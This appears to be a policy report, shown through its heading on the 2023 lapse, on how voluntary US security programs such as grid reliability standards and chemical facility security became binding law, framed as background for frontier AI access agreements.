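# How voluntary government-industry security programs became binding law

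## What makes a security program voluntary or binding

A voluntary security program is an arrangement between government and companies that no company is legally required to join. The United States government has started many of them, for power grids, chemical plants, pipelines and computer networks, usually by publishing recommended practices or offering help and asking firms to take part. Some of these programs later became duties that a regulator or contracting officer can enforce, a change called hardening in this report. Others have stayed voluntary, and at least one became binding law and then lapsed. The question is why their outcomes differed. It now applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time. Developers give government testers and selected partners early access to those models largely by agreement, some of it under Executive Order 14409, and nobody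 can yet say whether that access will stay voluntary.

### The instruments

Six kinds of legal instrument recur in these programs. They differ in whom they can bind and in the consequences of refusing.

| Instrument | Whom it can bind | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | In most cases, nobody | Nothing in law |
| Executive order | Federal agencies and officials; companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power | Usually nothing until a contract or regulation follows |
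| Contract clause | Firms that sign, and often their subcontractors | It loses the contract or cannot bid; if it lied about complying, it may face a fraud suit |
| Agency directive | The companies or agencies that the directive names | The penalty in the statute behind the directive |
| Regulation | Every covered entity, meaning a company or facility inside the rule's definition of who must comply | Fines, shutdown orders or other penalties that the statute allows |
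| Statute | Whomever its text covers | Whatever the text provides, which is sometimes nothing |

Guidance is the weakest of the six, and agencies can issue it without the public process that a regulation goes through. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research staff of Congress, reports in *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* that nearly everyone agrees a policy statement is not binding, but that there is less agreement about an interpretive rule, in which an agency explains how it reads a law. Guidance matters more than its legal status suggests, because a contract or a regulation can require companies to follow it. Companies can then be penalized for not following it, even though its text has hardly changed. Computer security recommendations from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory with no power to fine anyone, entered defense contracts in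 this way.

Executive orders sometimes have the force of law. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) traces that force to only two sources: the president's own constitutional powers and power delegated by Congress. Most orders instruct officials, so an order that invites companies into a program puts duties on the agencies that run it but not on the companies. An order that tells procurement officials to add a clause to their contracts does reach companies, through each contract that includes the clause. A later president can generally revoke either kind of order.

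A contract clause binds only firms that choose to do business with the government, but a firm that depends on defense work has little choice. Agencies can also adopt some clauses without public comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how agencies make rules, exempts contract matters from its comment requirement. A separate procurement statute still requires comment on clauses that cost contractors significant money.

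An agency with standing authority, meaning existing power to issue binding rules, can use a directive to quickly order named companies to act without waiting for Congress. The Transportation Security Administration did this to pipeline operators in 2021. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also issues "binding operational directives", but these bind federal civilian agencies, not private firms.

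### From statute to enforceable rule

Security statutes rarely spell out in detail what a company must do. Congress usually sets the aim and the penalties, outlines who must comply, and delegates the power to write the rest to an agency. It usually does this because the agency has the technical expertise. The agency must stay within the power it was given, but a valid regulation binds people and courts "to the same extent as a congressional statute", according to a 1987 appeals court ruling quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

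The standard route runs like this:

1. **Start.** Congress may order a rule and set a deadline. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency surveys its own field and picks its priorities, and accidents are among the things that prompt it. (An attack, accident or failure that lawmakers or officials cite as their reason for acting is a triggering incident.) The agency may publish an advance notice to collect views before it has a draft.
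2. **White House review.** The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reads drafts of "significant" rules, checks the estimate of costs and benefits, and asks whether the rule fits the president's policies. Reviews generally finish within 90 days, and OIRA can extend them once by 30, as Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) sets out.
3. **Proposed rule.** The agency publishes its plan in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and states which law gives it the power to act.
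4. **Public comment.** Anyone can write in. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days, and for complex rules sometimes 180 or more. This is not a vote: the agency has to justify the rule from the evidence on file, and it has to respond to the major criticisms.
5. **Second White House review.** OIRA reads the revised draft too.
6. **Final rule.** It takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule, the class with the largest economic effects. Congress can still strike it down by joint resolution, and a court can throw it out if the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its authority.

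If two reviews took 90 days each, and the comment period and the final wait took 60 days each, the total would be 300 days. The rest of the time goes to drafting, economic analysis, reading the comments and bargaining, and estimates of how long that takes vary a lot. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, followed 16 rules and found an average of about four years, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all rules. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, put the figure at about two and a half years for economically significant rules, and at more than four where the agency had published an advance notice. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), which reports those figures, cautions that the advance notice may cause the delay, or agencies may use it for the hard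 cases.

By contrast, the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median rulemaking time at about 13 months and argues that only certain agencies are slow. Part of the gap arises because Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda, whereas Cato counted from the first formal notice and included some rules that agencies finalized instantly. But agencies do differ. Cato found that the agency running Medicare needs just over a year for its median rule, while the workplace safety regulator, whose rules nearly always meet industry resistance, took a decade on average for its four rules. Security rules seem closer to the workplace kind because they put new costs on owners of plants and networks, who have reason to object, so the slow estimates are probably the better guide.

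The comment period also matters, because obligations can change before a rule becomes final. An analysis on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment found that agencies were more than six times as likely to remove a proposed obligation as to modify it, and that final rules added about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposals. A company that reads a proposed rule therefore knows roughly what subject its duties will concern, but not yet what they will be.

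An agency that finds "good cause" can skip the proposal and issue an interim final rule, which binds immediately, and take comments afterwards. Emergencies qualify, so this is the obvious tool after an attack, but agencies do not use it much for major rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 and reviewed 128 that agencies had issued without a prior proposal, many of them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten such rules a year.

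Politics can also lengthen the ordinary regulatory process. President Trump has imposed a "ten-for-one" policy, under which an agency that wants a new regulation must find ten old ones to repeal. This makes it harder to require security hardening by regulation, so contracts and directives look easier by comparison.

### Laws that expire, and votes that one senator can stop

A security program written into law can later lose that legal basis. Many security laws have a sunset clause, which makes the law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. These clauses help win over hesitant legislators, who can reason that the matter will come up again. But they also let opponents end a law by blocking its renewal, without needing the votes to repeal it.

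The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which is separate from the agency called CISA, is a current example. The law expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it only for short periods, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

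That date is the day federal funding runs out and has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Congress funds agencies through 12 annual appropriations bills, and when those are late it passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels for a few weeks or months. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another one is the most likely outcome this month, and that a senator on the appropriations committee expects it to last until February or March. Because agencies shut down without such a bill, most members feel they have to vote for one, and lawmakers attach smaller measures that would never get floor time on their own. CISA 2015 remains in force through one of those attachments, so its extension fails if the funding bill does.

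Congress also passes full laws inside large spending acts, including the first chemical facility security law in 2006, CISA 2015 and the 2022 cyber incident reporting law. The annual defense authorization bill can carry such laws too. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that business groups are pressing Congress to add a ten-year renewal of CISA 2015 to that bill. Congress can also use these bills to set a program back by forbidding an agency to spend money on writing, finishing or enforcing a particular rule. The ban blocks the rule for as long as it lasts but leaves the underlying statute unchanged.

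Attaching a security program to a larger bill matters so much because of how the Senate handles ordinary bills. Senators can debate at length, and ending debate over an objection normally takes 60 of the 100 votes and several days of floor time. For most uncontroversial bills, the leadership avoids this by asking for unanimous consent, which means that the bill passes if nobody objects. If a senator does object, the bill has to compete for floor time with budgets and nominations, and technical security programs rarely get it. Committee chairs can also block bills, since they decide which ones their committees take up. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for CISA 2015, has used his position to block a long-term renewal that has support in both parties.

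When a vote is blocked, the result depends on the existing law. If there is none, the program stays voluntary. If the law is permanent, the duty stays binding, because a repeal bill can stall just as easily. If the law is about to expire, it lapses.

### Codification and compulsion

News reports that a program has "become law" conflate codification with compulsion. Codification means that a statute names or authorizes the program, but it doesn't necessarily require anyone to join. Compulsion means that there is a duty backed by a penalty, such as a fine, a shutdown order or the loss of a contract.

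CISA 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with one another, but it doesn't require them to share anything. Congress has argued for more than a year over whether to keep the law.

A voluntary program can also become binding without a new statute. An agency with standing authority can turn its own recommendations into orders, and a procurement office can turn them into contract terms. Counting statutes is therefore a poor way to measure how binding programs have become, since it would wrongly include CISA 2015 and miss the 2021 pipeline directives. Writing a voluntary program into law may still make later requirements more likely, by giving the program a budget, an office and a definition of who counts as a member, or it may reduce the pressure for anything stronger. That question has to be answered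 from the cases.

### The record kept for each case

This report compares the programs by when each began, when a statute first named it, when a private company first faced an enforceable duty, and whether that duty lasted.

The third entry is the date on which an actual company could first have been penalized for refusing. A president's signature on a statute does not count if the statute only tells an agency to write rules. A proposed rule does not count either, because many proposed obligations never reach the final version. The time between the second and third entries shows how long delegation took. In some cases the third date comes before the second, because an agency or a contract imposed a duty before Congress did. Where no duty ever arose, the entry is "none". The fourth entry covers expiry, repeal, defeat in court and suspension, as of early December 2026.

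The eight cases are all American, so they were subject to the same Congress, rulemaking law and White House review. In each, companies at some stage took part in a security effort voluntarily, and what followed can be dated from official texts. The cases cover electric grid reliability, chemical plants, pipelines and water systems, the sharing of threat information, the reporting of cyber incidents, defense contractors, the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and a group of programs that never became binding.

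The report includes programs that stayed voluntary to help test explanations for why others became binding. Even if a triggering incident preceded every program that became binding, incidents would not explain the change if they were just as common before programs that stayed voluntary. The same comparison is needed to test theories of why industries regulate themselves, such as the idea that firms do it to head off stricter rules. A list of only binding laws would include every case where that strategy failed and none where it succeeded.

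Even so, the eight cases are not a random sample. Programs that became law leave statutes, dockets and court rulings, while programs that faded away leave much less, so the record probably still overrepresents programs that became law. Several of the cases also share an agency, a decade and a handful of famous attacks, so they amount to fewer than eight independent tests.

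## Electric grid reliability standards

American utilities followed common reliability rules for 39 years before anyone could fine them for breaking one. They needed these rules because a power grid is in effect one machine with thousands of owners. Electricity flows along every available path, and generators have to produce it at the instant customers use it, so one company's mistake can black out its neighbors within minutes. Each utility therefore has a strong interest in how its neighbors operate, which is a nearly ideal starting condition for a voluntary program.

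### A council without penalties

On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and southeastern Ontario. Congress did not pass a 1967 bill to create a national council to coordinate the power system, but the utilities formed their own council on June 1, 1968. That council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), credits the failed bill with stimulating the industry to act. This fits the theory that firms regulate themselves to avoid stricter rules, although utilities also had sound engineering reasons to cooperate.

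NERC's most important rule, the "N-1 criterion", required a utility to run its system so that losing any single line or generator, even the most critical one, would not set off a chain of failures. After such a loss, the utility had 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. Regional councils adapted the rules to local conditions and audited the companies that ran the grid, but a company that failed an audit had no duty to fix anything. NERC relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of its members, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

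Peer pressure suited an industry of regional monopolies. A typical utility owned its power plants and lines, seldom competed with its neighbors, and could usually recover the cost of reliability from its own customers. In the 1990s, federal policy opened transmission lines to rival sellers. Some utilities split generation from transmission, independent producers and power traders entered the market, and new regional operators began running lines they did not own. Spending on reliability now looked more like an expense that competitors could avoid.

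The task force wrote only that these changes had altered the industry's incentives and responsibilities, but its recommendations suggest what the problems were. It recommended that regulators make clear that companies could recover prudent reliability spending through transmission rates. It also recommended requiring every company operating on the high-voltage grid to join its regional council.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

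The 2003 blackout hit eight states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the U.S. cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* reported that, as power returned after the blackout, NERC's president told the magazine that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. Both turned out to be true. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Its alarm system had also failed, so its operators didn't understand what was happening.

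NERC's investigators found seven violations of its standards, and FirstEnergy had committed four:

- It did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first of those lines.
- It did not warn neighboring systems.
- It did not use its analysis tools to assess the state of the grid.
- Its monitoring equipment could not alert operators to important changes.

The other three involved the regional coordinators that were supposed to watch over the area. One coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was using out-of-date readings to monitor a live system. It also lacked the authority over FirstEnergy that NERC's rules assumed, because FirstEnergy had not signed the operator's agreement with transmission owners.

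None of the standards defined what a utility had to do about trees, so fines for breaking the rules would not by themselves have kept trees off the lines. The task force concluded that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted" the start of the blackout, and that wording seems appropriately cautious. The first of its 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory and enforceable, with penalties for noncompliance. It called on Congress to do this by passing the reliability provisions of two pending bills.

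Those provisions had precedents in draft bills for a mandatory system dating back to 1998. A House bill from the 2001–2002 Congress, the *National Electricity Reliability Act*, would have added a section 215 to the Federal Power Act and created an "electric reliability organization", the section number and name that Congress eventually used. NERC and many other electricity organizations already supported a mandatory system. They had good reason to, since a careful utility could still lose power because of a careless neighbor, and the industry would keep drafting the rules under these bills.

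The blackout triggered the law but probably affected its timing more than its content. Congress still took two years to enact it. The reliability provisions were part of a large energy bill that stalled in the Senate in November 2003, largely over a liability shield for makers of a gasoline additive. They became law on August 8, 2005, as part of that year's Energy Policy Act.

### How section 215 works

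Section 215 leaves the drafting to industry and gives the final decision to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission. As the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* sets it out, the system runs as follows:

1. **Certification.** FERC certifies one electric reliability organization. Its rules must make it independent of the companies it oversees, while still giving them fair representation.
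2. **Drafting.** That organization writes a standard and files it with FERC.
3. **Approval or return.** FERC approves the standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give due weight to the organization's technical expertise, but not on the question of how a standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves, it sends the standard back. It can also order the organization to submit a standard on a particular subject, but the section gives it no power to write one itself.
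4. **Compliance.** Once a standard takes effect, every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system must follow it. That system is roughly the high-voltage grid and the generators needed to keep it stable. Local distribution lines are outside it, and the section does not apply to Alaska or Hawaii.
5. **Penalties.** The organization can fine a violator after notice and a chance for a hearing. It then files the penalty with FERC, which can review it, and the penalty can take effect on the 31st day at the earliest. FERC can also investigate and fine companies on its own.

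The maximum fine comes from a part of the Federal Power Act other than Section 215. The 2005 law raised it to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since pushed it above $1.5 million.

Congress gave FERC 180 days to write the rules for this system. FERC finished them on February 2, 2006, according to FERC's *Electric Reliability*, two days before the deadline, and certified NERC later that year. NERC had already filed 107 standards for approval, many of them adapted from its voluntary rules. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them and told NERC to modify 56 of the 83. FERC chose not to wait for those changes, and all 83 became enforceable on June 18, 2007.

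NERC's fines have usually been far below the maximum. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement with an unnamed utility over 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards, 13 of which NERC rated as serious risks. The penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation, less than a tenth of the maximum for one violation for one day. The statute tends to lower fines because it requires a penalty to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take into account the company's efforts to fix it.

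### Cybersecurity rules that companies could opt out of

The task force found no evidence that the 2003 blackout was a cyberattack, but it found weak computer security at some of the companies it examined and recommended enforceable cybersecurity standards. There had been a warning in January 2003, when an internet worm called Slammer took down monitoring computers at an idle FirstEnergy nuclear plant.

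NERC adopted a voluntary cybersecurity standard, called Urgent Action 1200, in 2003. On June 1, 2006, it replaced that standard with eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and in August it asked FERC to make them binding. Their subjects included staff background checks, network and physical access, incident reporting, and recovery plans. FERC could approve them because Congress had included "cybersecurity protection" in section 215's definition of a reliability standard.

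FERC approved all eight critical infrastructure protection standards in January 2008 through Order 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). The order came six months after the formal proposal, less than half the median time that the Cato Institute found for federal rules. The industry had drafted the standards and was already supposed to be following them, which probably sped up approval. The order took effect on April 7, 2008, and companies had three years to reach full compliance.

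The problem was in the first of the eight standards, which required each company to identify its own "critical assets", such as important plants and substations, using a risk assessment method it chose. The company then listed its "critical cyber assets", the computers and networks essential to running them. Nearly all the other requirements applied only to items on the second list, so a company that decided it had no critical assets was still covered on paper but had very little to do. This worked much like self-attestation, because the company's own judgment determined whether most of the rules applied.

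FERC saw the risk at the time, and Order 706 told NERC to give companies more guidance on assessing their assets and to arrange outside reviews of their lists. It also told NERC to delete wording that let companies rely on "reasonable business judgment" or accept a risk instead of dealing with it. But FERC did not hold up the standards while NERC made the changes, and companies took advantage of the delay. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 29 percent of the companies that owned or ran power plants had reported at least one critical asset.

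NERC fixed the definition in two steps. Version 4 of the standards replaced each company's own method with fixed criteria. For example, any plant able to generate 1,500 megawatts or more automatically counted as critical. FERC approved that version in April 2012 but did not think NERC had done everything Order 706 required. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) therefore set a deadline of March 31, 2013 for a fully compliant version and ordered quarterly progress reports.

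Version 5, which FERC approved in November 2013, stopped treating assets as either critical or exempt. Companies now use common criteria to classify their grid control systems as high, medium or low impact, and they have some duties even for low-impact systems. Version 4 never took effect because Version 5 replaced it first. Companies had to comply with the rules for high- and medium-impact systems from July 1, 2016, more than eight years after Order 706.

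### Who pays, and who writes the rules

Before 2005 the regional councils jointly funded NERC, and their members included the companies under audit. The task force thought this threatened NERC's independence and asked for funding that a regulator would approve. Section 215 requires the reliability organization to spread its charges fairly among end users, the people and businesses that consume the electricity. NERC submits a budget to FERC each year and bills the utilities that serve customers, roughly in proportion to the electricity they deliver. The utilities pass the cost on to their customers, and a company can't withhold its dues because it dislikes a ruling.

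Industry still has much control over the text, though. NERC's standards normally need a two-thirds weighted vote from a ballot pool made up mostly of industry members. Critics say this lets companies write their own rules, and the critical asset definition is good evidence for that view. The industry produced a security standard that let each company decide whether most of it applied, and more than four years after FERC objected, NERC still hadn't fully answered the objections. The task force had made a similar point about the voluntary era, noting that vague or weak standards reflected at least as much on the companies that voted for them as on NERC.

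Defenders reply that the engineers who run the grid know best how to keep it stable, and that FERC can reject a standard, demand a new one or fine a company directly. This is a fair answer to the charge that the companies police themselves. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that standards take too long, because FERC can't write the fix itself, however many times it sends a standard back. However, Congress might well have taken longer to pass a law that gave the drafting to FERC, which would have had to build the technical knowledge that NERC already had.

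### Record of dates

The arrangement has lasted, and FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region* still describes the same division of labor.

| | Reliability standards | Cybersecurity standards |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | June 1, 1968 | 2003 |
| Statute first covered it | August 8, 2005 (without naming NERC) | August 8, 2005 |
| First enforceable duty | June 18, 2007 | April 7, 2008, phased in over three years |
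| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force, with the scope rewritten from 2016 |

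## Chemical facility security standards

Chemical companies depend on one another less than electric utilities do. A leak at one plant doesn't stop production at the next, but it can damage the reputation of the whole industry. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked poison gas that killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry responded with a voluntary program, and added a security code to it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed a binding law in 2006 and let it expire in 2023.

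### Responsible Care

The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted the Responsible Care program in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six original codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency response. They described what a company should have in place but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much.

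Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked anyway. They used the reports on toxic releases that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. About a third of the facilities belonged to Responsible Care members. The study went as follows:

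1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.
3. They combined the plant scores into company scores and compared how fast members and non-members improved, allowing for size, public visibility and how dirty each company was to begin with.

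Members polluted more than similar non-members and did not improve faster. In the main models they improved more slowly, but that gap was not statistically significant in models that compared each company only with itself over time. Few companies joined or left in those years, so these models had few changes in membership to compare. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that the program had not sped members up, but cautious about whether it had slowed them down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and it was the non-members whose progress accelerated after 1990.

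Companies chose whether to join, so a useful program could look ineffective if the firms with the hardest pollution problems signed up to get help. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, predicted each firm's membership from the circumstances of its other plants, which should affect whether the firm joins but not what the plant in question emits. In a sample of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they also found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, a loss of about a year's normal progress.

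Neither study measured security, and both covered a program without outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry made the second point itself, saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. The objection is reasonable, since King and Lenox had concluded that self-regulation probably needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties. They compared the program with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut a plant down.

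### The 2002 security code

The ACC's new security code required members to rank their sites by risk, look for weaknesses and fix them. The Justice Department and a national laboratory wrote one of the assessment methods companies could use, and the FBI worked with the ACC to set up a center for sharing threat warnings.

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) reported that after an American Chemistry Council (ACC) member improved security at a site, an outsider such as an insurer or a local police officer had to confirm that the improvements existed. No outsider had to judge whether the company had assessed its weaknesses properly or whether the improvements were enough, and the ACC had no way to make members comply. GAO's auditors saw new fences, cameras and guards at the ACC plants they visited, but the ACC had found most of those plants by asking for volunteers.

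A bigger problem was that most facilities with hazardous chemicals were outside the program. ACC members ran about 1,000 of the 15,000 facilities that held enough of these chemicals to need an EPA accident plan. According to an EPA official, the largest stocks of the most dangerous chemicals were at places that used chemicals, such as fertilizer suppliers and water treatment plants, rather than at the factories that made them. Some other trade groups had security codes or guidelines, but no agency tracked who followed them. EPA data showed that a worst-case toxic release at any of 123 facilities could put more than a million people at risk.

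The 7 percent figure probably makes the voluntary effort look smaller than it was. By 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had narrowed the 15,000 sites to 3,400 that it considered high-risk, and one of its officials testified that all but 20 percent of those took part in a measurable voluntary code. The remaining 680 or so were the difficulty, because DHS could not require them to do anything.

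### Five years of failed bills

EPA believed it could interpret the Clean Air Act, which it used to regulate accidental releases, to cover protection against attack as well. But it expected companies to sue and thought a specific law would work better, so it decided not to rely on the act for security and left the matter to Congress.

Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a chemical security bill in October 2001. At its first hearing, the ACC's president said the industry was already taking many voluntary steps and that the bill was the wrong vehicle, as EHS Today's *Bush Administration Sits Out Debate On New Chemical Safety Rules* reported. The Senate environment committee nevertheless approved a version unanimously on July 25, 2002. It would have required plants to send EPA their plans to address vulnerabilities, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Plant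 Security Act Approved in Senate Committee* (2002).

Then trade groups, including the ACC, the American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, signed a letter against the bill, arguing that it would separate security work from the planned homeland security department and give EPA extensive new authority. Salon (2003) reported that Republican senators who had voted for the bill in committee turned against it. The session ended before the full Senate acted, and Corzine reintroduced the bill in January 2003 (Government Executive, *Senator reintroduces chemical plant security bill*, 2003), but that attempt also failed.

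Environmental groups had good grounds for blaming industry lobbying, but they and the companies also disagreed about what security meant. The groups wanted the law to push companies toward "inherently safer technology", which means using less dangerous chemicals or storing smaller amounts. A plant with no chlorine gas can't release any, however poor its security. Companies replied that no security agency was qualified to make these engineering decisions, and that cutting stocks at one site could just move the danger elsewhere.

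By 2005 the ACC was asking for a law. Its representative told senators that DHS should set security standards, enforce them and penalize violators. In return, he asked that companies get credit for what they had already spent on security and that the federal law override state laws, so that companies would not face differing state rules. The ACC's members were by then paying for security that competitors outside the program could skip, so a universal rule would cost them relatively little. Many utilities had backed mandatory grid standards for a similar reason.

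The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2006) recorded how it voted on the remaining disputes when it took up a new bill in June 2006:

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the riskiest plants adopt safer technology unless it would be ineffective, too expensive or unfeasible | Failed, 5–11 |
| Override state and local laws that get in the way of the federal one | Failed, 7–9 |
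| Adjust the rules for port facilities that the Coast Guard already regulated | Failed, 8–8 |
| Forbid DHS to reject a plan for lacking a particular security measure, if the plan meets the standards | Passed by voice vote |
| Send the whole bill to the Senate | Passed, 15–0 |

Congress enacted neither this bill nor its House counterpart as a separate law. It combined parts of both into section 550 of the DHS spending act for 2007, which became law on October 4, 2006. The section was a few paragraphs long and was set to expire after three years. As the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* pointed out, it did not mention the two most controversial issues, state law and safer technology.

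Congress could pass the law because it left things out, and the three-year limit probably helped. The September 11 attacks prompted the law, although they did not involve a chemical plant, and terrorists did not attack an American chemical plant in the five years before it passed. The attacks led to a binding duty only after the industry changed its position and Congress had a spending bill that it needed to pass.

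### How the standards worked

Section 550 told DHS to issue an interim final rule within six months. The department published the rule on April 9, 2007, and it took effect on June 8, eight months after the statute. The grid standards had needed 22 months. The program was called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), and CISA later ran it for DHS. Shea and Tatelman (2007), in *Chemical Facility Security*, set out most of the original design:

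1. **Chemical list.** DHS listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest" with a threshold amount for each. It sorted them by what an attacker might do: release them on site, steal them to make a weapon, or sabotage them.
2. **Screening.** Any facility that had a threshold amount, or planned to, had to complete a questionnaire called the Top-Screen. DHS could presume that a facility was high-risk if it didn't answer.
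3. **Tiers.** DHS decided which facilities were high-risk and put them in one of four tiers, with stricter demands on the higher ones. In 2023 the high-risk group was about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities.
4. **Assessment and plan.** A high-risk facility assessed its own vulnerabilities and wrote a site security plan that met 18 performance standards, on matters such as the perimeter, access, background checks and computer security.
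5. **Approval and inspection.** DHS approved or rejected the plan, and inspectors checked whether the facility was following it, eventually about every two years.
6. **Penalties.** DHS had to explain a violation in writing and offer to discuss it, and then could order the company to comply by a set date. After that it could fine the company up to $25,000 a day and finally close the site. Nobody except the department could sue to enforce the law, so neighbors of a plant could not.

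DHS could also accept a plan that a company had written under an outside program, if it met the standards. That gave ACC members some of the credit they had asked for.

For example, an imaginary firm sells chlorine gas in 150-pound cylinders. The threshold for chlorine as a theft risk was 500 pounds, and DHS counted the total at the site rather than the amount in each cylinder. With three cylinders in stock, the firm has 450 pounds and no duty to report. A fourth brings the total to 600 pounds, and the firm has 60 days to file a Top-Screen.

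DHS might well decide that such a small stock isn't high-risk, in which case the firm would only have to report major changes. If DHS did assign the firm to a tier, the plan would deal mostly with theft. The firm might lock the cylinders in an alarmed cage, count them every evening, confirm who its customers are and have its staff checked for terrorist ties. It could also leave the program by switching from chlorine gas to liquid bleach. The law therefore encouraged safer chemicals, even though DHS could not require them.

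The program's quantity thresholds were contentious because they determined how many facilities it covered. In 2007, propane dealers protested that the draft list would cover them, as did universities, which keep small amounts of many chemicals. When DHS finished the list that November, it raised the propane threshold from 7,500 pounds to 60,000.

Section 550 exempted five kinds of facility:

- public water systems
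- wastewater treatment works
- sites that the Defense Department or the Energy Department owned or operated
- sites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated
- port facilities under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002

Some of these exemptions left larger security gaps than others. Port facilities already had to submit security plans to the Coast Guard and carry them out. A different 2002 law required large water systems only to assess their vulnerabilities and prepare for emergencies, not to adopt any security measures. A water plant and a factory could therefore store chlorine in identical tanks, but only the factory would need a plan to protect them.

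The ban on prescribing particular measures came almost unchanged from the Senate committee's amendment. DHS could reject a plan for failing a performance standard but not for lacking a specific measure such as a fence. This suited an industry whose sites ranged from refineries to warehouses, but reviewers had no checklist and had to judge each plan individually.

### The backlog and the 2014 act

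By late 2011 companies had sent DHS thousands of site security plans, and the department had not approved any. An internal memo leaked that December listed poor training and planning among the causes. In April 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 plans. Companies were still legally required to answer the questionnaire and submit the required documents. But inspectors could not yet check sites against approved plans, so the main part of the program bound almost no one for its first five years.

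The ban on checklists must have slowed reviews, but management failures probably mattered more, since DHS worked much faster once it changed its procedures. Short renewals didn't help either, because it is hard to recruit and train inspectors for a program that may end within the year. Congress kept moving the expiry date in spending bills, sometimes by only a few months. *Chemical Facility Security* (Shea, 2012) gave the date as March 27, 2013, and by mid-2014 it was October 4, 2014, according to *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (Shea, 2014).

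In December 2014 Congress passed a separate law, the Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act, which authorized the program for four years. It also let facilities in the two lower tiers get quick approval by adopting a set of specific measures from DHS guidance and certifying that they had done so. In effect, DHS could now offer as an option the checklist it could not impose. By April 2017 only 2 of 2,496 eligible facilities had used this option, but most had already written ordinary plans by then, so this is weak evidence that companies disliked checklists. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that DHS also began checking the information facilities reported about themselves and revised its method for assigning tiers. Meanwhile, DHS worked off the backlog.

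### The 2023 lapse

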